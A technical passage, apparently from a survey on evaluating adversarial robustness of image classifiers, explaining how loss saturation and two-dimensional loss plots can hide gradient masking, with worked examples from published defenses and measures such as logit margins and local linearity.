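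An attack that uses logits can still fail. The attack that distillation was built to stop had an earlier version that used logits, and that version failed too. It weighted every logit equally, so a change from −100 to −90 counted as much as a change from 10 to 0, although only the second can affect the answer. Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), uses a loss that compares the target class only with its strongest competitor.

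### Classifiers that read ballots

Saturation can also occur in a model with no defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* considers the risk that a dishonest printer could add faint noise to the empty bubbles on a ballot so that a scanner would count them as votes. It trained six kinds of model to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble. Each was trained once on 42,679 scans of clearly empty or filled bubbles, and once on these scans plus 423,703 "swatches", artificial marks that are hard to classify.

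They then ran 20-step PGD on three of the models, using 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, and counted the images whose gradient was exactly zero at the first step:

| Model | Training images | Filled bubbles | Empty bubbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Either set | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN (3 convolutional layers) | Bubbles | 500 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Bubbles and swatches | 498 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Bubbles | 500 | 500 |
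| ResNet-20 | Bubbles and swatches | 23 | 156 |

The probability of the wrong class seems to determine whether the gradient is zero. SimpleCNN trained on bubbles gave the correct class a probability of 1.0 for both filled and empty bubbles. For empty bubbles, the wrong class had an average probability of 1.4 × 10⁻²¹, and no gradient was zero. For filled bubbles, the wrong class had a probability of zero, and every gradient was zero.

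To find the cause, the researchers recomputed ResNet-20's last layer by hand for two similar-looking swatches. The swatch with a usable gradient had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which give the wrong class a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The other had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and the researchers report that the wrong class's probability underflowed to zero. Both entries of the gradient at the softmax were then zero. Each earlier layer multiplies the gradient it receives, so the gradient at the image was also zero.

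This account is incomplete in one detail, because a margin of 97.8 gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which 32-bit arithmetic can still store with reduced precision. The probability becomes zero only if the hardware or software discards such small numbers. The researchers also suspect TF32, a shorter number format that graphics processors use for convolutions. It has less precision than the 32-bit format but the same range of exponents, so it would make the logits less accurate without making small numbers vanish much sooner. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic, where $e^{-m}$ stays above zero until the margin is about 745, would test the explanation directly, but the researchers did not try this on their models.

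### What a different loss changed

The researchers next replaced cross-entropy in the attack with the logit margin. They started from the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that Croce and Hein had designed to be unaffected by the scale of the logits:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{-M}{z_{\text{highest}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

Here $M$ is the logit margin, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. A ballot classifier has only two logits, so the researchers kept just the numerator. The table gives robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with each loss:

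| Model and training images | Attack's loss | 8/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN, bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| | Margin | 100% | 100% | 58.4% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, bubbles and swatches | Cross-entropy | 82.5% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | Margin | 82.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
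| | Margin | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, bubbles and swatches | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, bubbles and swatches | Cross-entropy | 100% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Margin | 100% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, so any accuracy above zero in the last column is a failure of the attack. The two losses gave almost the same results for the linear classifier and for CaiT, one of two transformer networks.

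The zero gradients explain many of the cross-entropy results. If the gradient is zero at the starting image, PGD without a random start can't move the image, however large the budget. SimpleCNN trained on bubbles had zero gradients on half of the images and kept 50.0% accuracy at the largest budget, while ResNet-20 trained on bubbles had them on all images and kept 100%. For ResNet-20 trained with swatches, 17.9% of the images had zero gradients, and accuracy under ordinary PGD was 16.6% at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255. Auto-PGD was even less effective against this model, possibly because its longer steps carried images into other saturated areas.

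(FGSM is harder to explain. It reduced the accuracy of ResNet-20 trained on bubbles to zero at the largest budget, although a zero gradient should have left every image unchanged. The implementation may have differed.)

A zero gradient does not prove that a classifier is fragile. At 8/255, ResNet-20 trained on bubbles kept 100% accuracy under the margin attack too, so the cross-entropy attack's result may have been right even though the attack was useless. By contrast, at 4/255 the same architecture trained with swatches had 16.8% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the margin attack.

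### Telling saturation from robustness

A flat loss plot can mean that the classifier is robust near the image, that the loss has saturated, or that the image lies in a region of confidently wrong answers. The logit margin helps to tell these apart:

| Situation | Loss for the correct class | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Robust near the image | Low | Positive, and falls little for its size |
| Saturated loss | Almost or exactly zero | Positive, but may fall a long way |
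| Confidently wrong | High | Negative |

Suppose two classifiers both have a margin of 110 at the image, but at the edge of the box the first has a margin of 100 and the second a margin of 5. On an axis from 0 to 5, both cross-entropy plots look flat, since a margin of 5 gives a loss of only 0.0067. A margin plot shows that the second classifier has lost 95% of its margin and is close to an error. The margin has to be a difference between logits, because the difference between two saturated probabilities is as flat as the loss. A steady margin is evidence of robustness only within the plotted slice, since a plot with random axes can look flat even when other directions lead to errors.

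The other option is to divide all the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Croce and Hein tried constants of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on a published CIFAR-10 defense. Without this division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits was enough to make the attack effective.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attacked what appears to be the same model, with these results at 8/255:

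| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.30% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| PGD with the logit margin | 40.07% |
| PGD with cross-entropy on rescaled logits | 40.12% |
| AutoAttack | 39.77% |

Their method chooses a new constant at every step. It scales the logits so that the gap between the two highest becomes a chosen value $t$, and it treats the scaling factor as fixed when computing the gradient. With two classes and an original margin of $m$, the gradient with respect to the margin then has size

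$$\frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{t}{1 + e^{t}}$$

The gradient after rescaling is largest at $t \approx 1.28$. For a margin of 110, it is then about 0.0025, compared with 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ before rescaling. An earlier version of the method used $t = 1$, which gives a gradient only about 3% smaller, so the 0.03-point difference between the two versions on this model is unsurprising.

Yu, Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy attacks in general to floating-point errors. But on most of the other CIFAR-10 models they tested at this budget, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by only one to three points. Rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which could explain a drop of that size even without rounding errors.

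Saturation can also be too mild to detect by checking for zero gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a defense that biased the cross-entropy loss during training. The resulting gradient masking was hard to detect without an attack that rescaled the logits by a suitable constant, which the attacker had to search for.

Multiplying the last layer's weights by a large factor can make any classifier's plot flatter. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, tried factors from 0.25 to 50 and measured the loss along the path of a weak attack. In their example, the loss rose from the first step with a factor of 0.5, but with a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant before rising sharply.

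Suppose the margin falls steadily from 10 at the image to zero at the decision boundary. The loss rises above 0.01 when the margin drops below 4.6, which is 54% of the way to the boundary. If all logits are 50 times larger, the loss stays below 0.01 until 99% of the way there, so the flat region is nearly twice as wide even though the boundary has not moved.

### Flat regions of wrong answers

Confidence has the same effect on the other side of the decision boundary. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) ran ten-step PGD against four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights at each step. The curvature peaked at about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising before it levelled off. The peak marks the decision boundary, and beyond it the attack enters what they call an uncanny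 valley, where the network is confident and wrong.

Their measure of curvature is proportional to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j(1 - p_j)$$

With two classes, this value is 0.5 at the decision boundary and close to zero wherever the network is confident, so it can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A loss plot over the input can slope even where the loss has low curvature over the weights. At a margin of −20, the loss for the correct class is 20 and changes by almost exactly 1 per unit of margin, so the plot is a straight incline unless the logits have stopped changing. If the plot instead uses the predicted class, as it might for an unlabeled image, the loss is almost zero across the whole region, just as it is around a confident correct prediction. Marking the correct and predicted classes on the plot avoids confusing these two cases.

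Adversarial training moved these regions further from the input but did not remove them. In networks trained with budgets above 5/255, a 20-step attack with a budget of 12/255 stayed where the curvature was high, but a 50-step attack with a budget of 24/255 reached a flat region.

### When the logits are flat too

A margin plot cannot reveal masking if the logits themselves barely change near the image. Goodfellow's rounding function from 2018 is an extreme case. It replaces each pixel value $x$ with

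$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

where $\lceil cx \rceil$ is $cx$ rounded up to a whole number. With $c = 255$, the function leaves ordinary 8-bit images unchanged, so a classifier placed after it gives the same answers as before and is just as easy to fool. But its output is constant between one pixel level and the next.

Goodfellow used this example against CLEVER, a score that estimates how large a perturbation a model can withstand from gradients at random nearby points. All the sampled gradients would be zero, so CLEVER would rate the model as extremely robust. CLEVER assumes the function has no jumps, but replacing each jump with a steep ramp satisfies that assumption and changes the result little. If the ramps take up a millionth of each step, there is a 99.7% chance that none of the 3,072 values in a random point near a CIFAR-10 image falls on a ramp.

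*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) responds that saturated outputs do not affect the score because it uses logits. It adds that attackers can bypass many staircase functions with a smooth substitute, as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding. Using logits does not help when units inside the network saturate, a case Goodfellow also mentions. On a loss or margin plot, a wider range makes the staircase visible. A plot narrower than one pixel level can be perfectly flat, while one that spans a perturbation budget of 8/255 crosses eight steps in each direction.

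Label smoothing can weaken gradients without making them zero. *Guidance Through Surrogate* reports experiments on CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM examples that started from large random noise. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was about zero without smoothing and about 75% with heavy smoothing and the same noise. Smoothing had a much smaller effect on networks trained on ten-step attacks.

This network's outputs are far from saturated. The smoothed labels gave the correct class a target of 25% and each of the nine others 8.3%. A network that meets these targets has a margin of only $\ln 3$, or 1.1, and a loss of 1.39. The weight on the correct class's logit in the attack's gradient is 0.75, far too large to round to zero, so rescaling the logits should help little. The researchers argue instead that label smoothing makes the network's loss surface smooth close to the training images, while errors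 remain further out.

Smoothing could also have made the training more effective, so the rise from zero to 75% doesn't by itself prove that the robustness was false. Stronger evidence comes from an attack that took its directions partly from a second network without masked gradients. The attack significantly lowered the accuracy of published defenses that used heavy smoothing, even though they had generally passed the usual checks for masking. A loss plot of such a model would need an axis from a similar source, because the model's own gradient may not lead out of the smooth area.

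## How a two-dimensional slice can mislead

Researchers also use loss plots to argue that a defense does not mask its gradients. Guesmi and Shafique did so for DRIFT, which they presented at ICLR 2026. DRIFT puts four small trainable filters in front of a fixed ImageNet classifier and sends each image through one of them, chosen at random. Training pushes the gradients computed through different filters towards being perpendicular to each other, so a change computed for one filter is less likely to work on another.

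Guesmi and Shafique plotted the loss over a tiny square around one image, along two random directions of length 1. The surface was almost a tilted plane, and the loss varied by only 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ across it. They took this as evidence that the defense does not rely on obfuscated gradients.

The plot does support a narrower claim. Very close to this image, the average loss has no visible jumps, plateaus or leftover noise in the plotted plane. But it gives no information about the loss at the distances an attack can reach, or about how easily an attacker can estimate the average gradient. The plot averages over 128 draws, whereas the attacks in the paper's main results averaged over five. In a separate test on one classifier, more draws made the attack much stronger:

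| Budget | Robust accuracy, 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

Robust accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, so even the last column may be too high. If the choice of filter is the only randomness, an attacker could compute the exact average from four gradients per step, one for each filter. The paper doesn't report this attack.

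DRIFT's training uses two penalties to separate the gradients, and they raised one classifier's measured robust accuracy from 3.7% to 53.8%. The penalties may have made harmful changes rarer, or only harder to find with five draws. A plot of the averaged loss cannot show which.

No independent evaluation of DRIFT appears to have been published. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) calls DRIFT a direct precedent for its own defense but omits it from its main comparisons. DRIFT's true robustness is therefore unknown, and nobody has shown that the defense fails.

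### Why random directions hide slopes

The slope of the loss along a direction of length 1 is the gradient's length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two. For any $N$ directions at right angles to one another, the squared cosines with the gradient add up to 1. A random direction favours none of them, so its squared cosine is on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2 \phi\right] = \frac{1}{N}$$

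The typical cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and 0.0026 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. For CIFAR-10, fewer than one in 30 million random directions has a cosine larger than 0.1 in absolute value. Adding a second random axis helps little, since the gradient's projection onto a random plane typically has only about 2.6% of the gradient's length for CIFAR-10.

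The comparison is similar for directions made of plus and minus ones. Let $r$ be a random vector of signs. In the linear approximation, a step of size $\varepsilon$ along it changes the loss by $\varepsilon \sum_i r_i g_i$. The products of different terms average to zero, so the typical size of the change is

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i^2} = \varepsilon \|g\|_2$$

FGSM matches every sign and raises the loss by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, or $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$. If the entries of the gradient follow a normal distribution, the ratio between the two changes is

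$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2N}{\pi}}$$

The ratio is about 44 for CIFAR-10 and 310 for the larger photograph. It is smaller when a few pixels dominate the gradient. For example, it is only 5.5 if 30 entries of the gradient have equal size and the rest are zero.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a linear loss, and FGSM raises it from 0.1 to 3.1, which is high enough to guarantee an error. A step of the same size along a random sign direction typically changes the loss by only 0.07. A plot with two such directions as axes looks smooth and almost flat, even though the classifier has no defense and a single gradient step fools it.

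The same calculation explains most of what the DRIFT plot shows. On one of the defended classifiers, Guesmi and Shafique measured a median gradient length of 1.67, using gradients averaged over the random draws. For a gradient of that length, the typical slope along a random direction of length 1 is 0.0043. With a slope of that size along each axis, the loss would vary by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ over the plot's small square. The plotted variation is about a third of this. Gradient lengths differed more than tenfold between images, so a difference of this size is unremarkable.

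The calculation also suggests that the axes had length 1, as the paper states. If the directions had consisted of plus and minus ones, the expected variation would have been about 0.06, more than a thousand times what the plot shows.

A gradient of length 1.67 is large enough to matter to an attacker. Ye and colleagues give the largest first-order rise in the average loss of a randomized model as

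$$\varepsilon \left\| \mathbb{E}_r\left[g_r\right] \right\|_1$$

where $g_r$ is the gradient for the random choice $r$. With normally distributed entries and DRIFT's budget of 4/255, this comes to about 8. A loss above 6.9 guarantees an error with 1,000 classes. The real loss may not rise that far, because it is not linear across the box, but the plotted variation of 0.00005 clearly does not limit what an attack can achieve.

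Perfectly separating the filters would not remove the common slope. If the gradients through four filters are equal in length and perpendicular to each other, their average is still half as long as each gradient.

Guesmi and Shafique also compared the computed gradient with slopes measured from differences in the loss, along ten random directions per image. The median gap was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the step length, which they took as a sign that the gradients were informative. But the gap is at least as large as the slopes the gradient predicts, which are typically only about 0.004, so a gradient of zero might have matched the measurements just as well. Repeating the comparison along the gradient itself, where the predicted slope is 1.67, would be a far more sensitive test.

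### Why random directions hide curvature

Random directions hide a sharp bend even more thoroughly than a slope. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It has $N$ principal directions at right angles, with curvatures $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$. Along a direction $u$ of length 1, the curvature is

$$u^{\top} H u = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \cos^2 \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the angle between $u$ and principal direction $i$. Each squared cosine averages $1/N$, so the expected curvature along a random direction is

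$$\mathbb{E}\left[u^{\top} H u\right] = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = \frac{\text{trace}(H)}{N}$$

A CIFAR-10 input has 3,072 dimensions. If the loss around it has a curvature of 3,072 in one direction and zero in every perpendicular direction, its average curvature is 1. If one of those perpendicular directions instead has a curvature of −3,072, the average is zero.

In the earlier three-input example, the $a$–$c$ slice is flat except for a ripple about 0.02 high, although changing $b$ raises the loss to 2.1. A random plane would probably reveal the steep rises in loss, because with only three inputs most planes include a direction that changes $b$ noticeably.

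An image offers many more ways to miss them. Suppose that $b$ is now a weighted average of 3,072 pixel changes $\delta_i$, where each $s_i$ is a fixed sign:

$$b = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \delta_i$$

Each change may again be anywhere between −1 and 1. An attacker who follows the pattern of signs reaches $b = 1$, and the term $2b^2$ adds 2 to the loss. A random sign vector typically gives $b = 0.018$ and adds 0.00065. The rise is about 3,000 times smaller in the random direction, whereas the rise from a slope spread evenly over the same pixels is about 55 times smaller. A random slice through a sharply curved surface can therefore look like a gently tilted plane, much like the DRIFT plot.

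Random axes still show bends that occur in many directions, because those bends all contribute to the average. This is why they could reveal the roughness of the k-winners-take-all network and the bumps around the CLP classifier's digits. Random axes are much less suited to finding the single bend along the FGSM line that appears after catastrophic overfitting.

*Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) shows the same effect at saddle points in plots over a network's weights. At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. In one artificial example, slightly more than half of the directions curved upwards and nearly all of the others curved downwards by the same amount. Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random slices had the shape of a saddle. Most of the others looked like a minimum, because the curvature along a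 random direction is an average over all of these directions, and slightly more of them curved upwards.

Random slices also made saddle points look like minima in two trained CIFAR-10 networks. At the trained weights, the curvatures of the loss ranged from −16.4 to 5,007.9 for a ResNet-56 and from −109.1 to 1,937.5 for a DenseNet-121. The saddles became visible when Böttcher and Wheeler plotted the loss along the directions of most positive and most negative curvature. For the DenseNet, a short move in the direction of most negative curvature reached a loss less than a tenth of the lowest in the random slice.

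The algebra is the same for a plot over inputs, but the gradient is usually not zero at an image under attack, so the slope may dominate the plot even when the curvature is large. Second derivatives at a single point also miss much of the bending in a ReLU network, because it happens at kinks.

Random slices are still useful for measuring average curvature if there are many of them. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted parabolas to the loss along many random lines and recovered the trace of $H$ about as quickly as a standard method that needs second derivatives. One or two lines, however, give little indication of the extremes of curvature.

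### Grids, ranges and selected images

Better axes do not help if the grid misses the feature. With 41 points from −8/255 to 8/255 along each axis, neighbouring points are 0.4/255 apart. A spike 0.1/255 wide at a random position on a line has a one in four chance of including a grid point. A randomly placed spot that wide in both directions of a plane has a one in sixteen chance.

A plot can also miss errors that lie beyond the range of its axes. For the networks trained with heavy label smoothing, a plot that stops well before the edge of the box might show only the smooth area near the image.

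Scaling a direction to length 1 makes it harder to notice how little of the allowed box a plot covers. A reader could take the 3/255 label on the DRIFT plot to mean that the plot reaches three quarters of the way to the edge of the 4/255 box, but it stops far short of that. A second axis showing how much each pixel value changes would prevent this misreading.

Because plotting software stretches the vertical axis to fit the data, plots that compare two models should use the same vertical range. A shared range may flatten small features, so a close-up with its own labelled range is also useful.

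The choice of image can also mislead. Suppose a model's loss surface is misleading around 80% of images and smooth around the rest. If a researcher draws plots for ten random images, there is an 89% chance that at least one looks smooth. Publishing only that plot would give the wrong impression, even if every value in it were correct. Choosing the image at random before drawing any plots avoids this bias, though a plot for one image is still weak evidence about the others.

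### Plotting a different loss

The plots published with Guided Adversarial Training (GAT), a single-step defense from 2020, were more informative than DRIFT's. One axis followed the signed gradient and the other was perpendicular to it. The loss surfaces were smooth for the GAT and PGD-trained networks and convoluted for an FGSM-trained network. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* presents GAT's smooth surface as verification that GAT does not mask gradients.

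The paper's guided loss made the FGSM-trained network look smoother than cross-entropy did. For an altered image $\tilde{x}$, this loss is

$$-p_y(\tilde{x}) + \max_{i \neq y} p_i(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \left\| p(\tilde{x}) - p(x) \right\|_2^2$$

where $p$ is the list of class probabilities and $\lambda$ was 25 in the plots. Part of the extra smoothness may come from the squared term, which makes small changes look smaller next to large ones. Suppose that a two-class network starts out certain of the right answer. Moving all of the probability to the wrong class raises the guided loss by 52, and moving a tenth of it raises the loss by 0.7, or 1.3% as much. Without the squared term, the smaller move would produce 10% of the full rise.

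The network itself is equally easy to fool whichever loss the plot uses. These are the CIFAR-10 results for three training methods, with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | FGSM | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 54.6% | 47.0% | 44.6% |
| GAT | 57.4% | 53.1% | 47.3% |

A smoother guided loss can help an attacker, so it is worth plotting, but its smoothness is not evidence that the classifier is robust or that its cross-entropy gradients have become useful.

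For GAT, the smooth plots were consistent with the results of stronger attacks. Increasing PGD from 500 to 1,000 steps did not change robust accuracy, and using 1,000 restarts lowered it by only about one point on 1,000 images. In 2025, You and Lee retested a GAT network and measured 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the original 47.3%.

However, the table also shows that switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered GAT's robust accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 2.4 points for PGD training, a difference that the plots did not reveal. A single attack with the guided loss found most of GAT's extra errors, reducing its accuracy to 47.8%. GAT's cross-entropy surface was smooth around the plotted image, but an attack on cross-entropy still missed errors around other images.

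### A plot alongside a test with random gradients

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) paired loss plots with a more direct test of the gradient. They studied defenses that try to remove an attacker's changes by compressing an image and reconstructing it before classification. Some compression models fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, and the researchers wanted to know whether this realism makes the classifier robust or only masks its gradients.

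Räber and colleagues plotted the loss for an undefended ImageNet classifier and for the same classifier behind CRDR, a compression model with adjustable realism, at low and high realism. All three plots were of successful 100-step PGD attacks. The two CRDR surfaces were spiky, which the researchers interpreted as some gradient masking. They reported the standard deviation of the loss across each surface as 0.054 without a defense, 0.334 with low realism and 0.316 with high realism. Because the standard deviation was no higher with high realism than with low, they concluded that high realism did not add masking.

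The standard deviation is a poor measure of spikiness, though, because a smooth slope also raises it. An even ramp that climbs by 1.16 from one side of the plot to the other has a standard deviation of 0.33, about the same as the spiky low-realism surface. Subtracting the best-fitting plane first, or measuring differences between neighbouring points, would capture spikiness better. Low variation also does not indicate robustness, since the undefended classifier had by far the least.

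The other test replaced part of the attack's gradient with random numbers. It used Hyperprior, a compression model without the added realism. In ordinary PGD, the gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the compression model. Räber and colleagues substituted a random vector for the gradient through Hyperprior and ran 400 steps on 5,000 images:

| Gradient through Hyperprior | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
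|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.9% | 77.8% |
| Random | 79.2% | 76.6% |

Accuracy without an attack was 79.2%, so neither version lowered it much. The real gradient was no more useful than noise, so the high accuracy under PGD was not evidence of robustness. Another attack, which took its gradients from a network trained to imitate Hyperprior, confirmed this by reducing accuracy to 1.0% at 4/255.

Comparing an attack with random numbers does not require judging how rough a picture looks, and it covers thousands of images. However, it detects only severe masking, because an attack may do much better than random numbers and still miss many errors.

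Räber and colleagues did not publish a loss plot for Hyperprior or a random-gradient result for CRDR, so the two kinds of evidence concern different models. Longer attacks provide better evidence for CRDR. At 4/255, increasing PGD from 10 to 400 steps reduced accuracy from 36.1% to 19.2% with high realism and from 16.2% to 7.7% with low realism. Accuracy remained higher with high realism, and the last doubling of the steps changed each accuracy by less than one percentage point. This supports the claim that realism makes attacks harder, but ordinary PGD can level off below the true maximum loss, so some masking may remain.

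### Reading flatness as robustness

You and Lee used flatness as direct evidence of robustness. Their method replaces the cross-entropy loss in adversarial training with an upper bound on it:

$$L(z) + (\tilde{z} - z) \cdot \nabla_z L(z) + \frac{1}{4}\left\|\tilde{z} - z\right\|_2^2$$

Here $z$ and $\tilde{z}$ are the logits for the original and the altered image, and $L(z)$ is the cross-entropy loss for the original. The factor of 1/4 works because the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is at most 1/2. Minimizing the bound discourages large changes in the logits, which tends to flatten the loss around the training images.

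A plot by You and Lee shows the loss around one CIFAR-10 image, along its gradient and a random direction, for a network trained with Kim and colleagues' method, which tests several points on the FGSM line. The loss surface was much flatter when training used the bound. From this, You and Lee infer that the network is less sensitive to small changes and resists unseen attacks better.

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 37.2% to 41.5%, which supports the inference in this case. But flatness would be a poor way to rank different methods. The random-start training of Wong and colleagues gave 43.3% without the bound, more than the flattened network's 41.5%. Adding the bound lowered this to 38.5% and reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 84.3% to 71.1%.

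You and Lee suggest that the bound may have smoothed the loss around poor training attacks, in regions that were uninformative or misleading. If so, errors remained elsewhere, and a slice through the smoothed region would look better even though the classifier had become less robust.

They acknowledge that one image gives a limited view, and also report the largest curvature of the loss at each of 1,000 test images. This covers more images than the plot and looks for the sharpest direction instead of relying on a random one. However, it still measures curvature only at the image itself, and saturated outputs can also produce a low value.

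### Which inferences hold

A slice can prove that a classifier is vulnerable but not that it is robust, because it leaves out almost all of the inputs within the perturbation budget. Any plotted point that lies within the budget, has valid pixel values and receives the wrong label is an adversarial example.

If the plot is jagged when the model's random choices are held fixed, the gradient at one point doesn't reliably predict the loss a short distance away. A failed gradient attack is then only weak evidence of robustness, and it makes sense to try larger steps, restarts, averaging or an attack that doesn't use gradients. But the plot doesn't show that any of these will succeed. The ALP classifier on MNIST, for example, had a bumpy loss surface but was fairly robust.

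A smooth plot along the gradient shows how far along that line the slope at the image accurately predicts the loss. Researchers can check this by comparing the rise in loss at the edge of the box with the predicted $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$. If the two agree and the label is still correct, a bend on this line did not cause the single-step attack to fail. The loss may still be higher in another direction, and the gradient may not lead there. For instance, the plot of Ensemble Everything Everywhere with fixed randomness was smooth even though CrossMax was misdirecting attacks.

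A smooth plot along random axes is the weakest evidence that gradients are not masked. It suggests that the loss has no widespread jumps or noise at the plotted scale, but it doesn't show the slope an attacker would follow or a bend confined to a few directions. A simple control is to plot the undefended classifier's loss on the same axes, with the same range and vertical scale. If that surface is just as smooth, the original plot is not evidence for the defense.

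## Measuring over many inputs what a plot shows at one

A loss plot covers one image, but masking can affect only some images. Suppose a classifier's gradients mislead attacks on 5% of images. A 95% chance of including an affected image then requires plotting the loss around 59 randomly chosen images. With 41 × 41 grids, that takes about 99,000 forward passes, and someone still has to judge every surface by eye.

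Measures that summarize the loss surface around each image as a number can be computed over a whole test set. The approximation ratio compares the losses that two attacks reach, while gradient alignment and PertAlign compare gradients at two points. Other measures compare the loss with its linear approximation or track the loss during an attack.

### The largest gap within the budget

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss departs from the prediction that the gradient makes. With the weights and label left out of the notation, their local linearity measure is

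$$\gamma(x) = \max_{\delta \in [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^N} \left| L(x + \delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

On a loss plot, the linear prediction is a plane that touches the surface at the original image. γ is the largest vertical distance between the surface and the plane anywhere in the box, including in directions the plot doesn't show.

In the three-input example, the loss at the start is 0.1 and the gradient is (0.5, 0, 0), so the linear prediction is $0.1 + 0.5a$. The gap is largest at $a = -1$ and $b = \pm 1$, where the loss is 2.1 and the prediction is −0.4, so γ = 2.5. A plot of the $a$–$b$ slice contains these points, but in the $a$–$c$ slice the largest gap is only 0.5.

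γ limits how much the loss can change within the budget. For every permitted $\delta$,

$$|L(x + \delta) - L(x)| \leq |\delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(x)$$

To prove this, add and subtract the predicted change:

$$L(x + \delta) - L(x) = \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x) + \left[L(x + \delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)\right]$$

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms, and the size of the bracketed term is at most γ. In the example, the loss changes by 2.0 at $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, and the bound is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0.

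Because cross-entropy is never negative, γ also limits the slope. Let $\delta$ be the FGSM step, for which the gradient $g$ predicts a rise of $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$. The opposite step should lower the loss by the same amount, give or take γ, but cannot take it below zero:

$$0 \leq L(x - \delta) \leq L(x) - \varepsilon \|g\|_1 + \gamma(x)$$

The predicted rise is therefore at most $L(x) + \gamma(x)$. Substituting this into the bound gives, for every permitted $\delta$,

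$$L(x + \delta) \leq 2\left(L(x) + \gamma(x)\right)$$

If an image has a loss of 0.05 and a γ of 0.1, the loss stays at or below 0.3 throughout the box, and the classifier is right everywhere in it. A misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.69, so if the box contains one, $L(x) + \gamma(x)$ must be at least 0.35. Qin and colleagues derive a different limit on the slope from a quadratic approximation of the loss, but likewise conclude that a small γ and a small loss at the image are enough to keep the loss low in the box.

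### Training with few and many steps

Qin and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 networks on PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 and different numbers of steps, and measured γ on the training images. The strongest attack in their tests targeted each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts.

| PGD steps in training | Typical γ | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
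| 1 | About 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | About 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | About 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | About 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | About 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

These figures agree with plots of the loss around a photograph of a deer along an adversarial and a random direction. The loss surface was highly non-linear after one-step training and much smoother after eight-step training. γ shows that this difference was not limited to the deer photograph.

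The researchers then trained networks to have a small γ, a method they call local linearity regularization (LLR). The full training loss is

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(x) + \mu\,|\delta_{\text{LLR}} \cdot \nabla_x L(x)|$$

where $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ is the point at which the search found the largest gap, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the two penalties. To isolate the effect of linearity, they set $\mu$ to zero and compared the result with adversarial training:

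| Training | Search steps | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| Linearity | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
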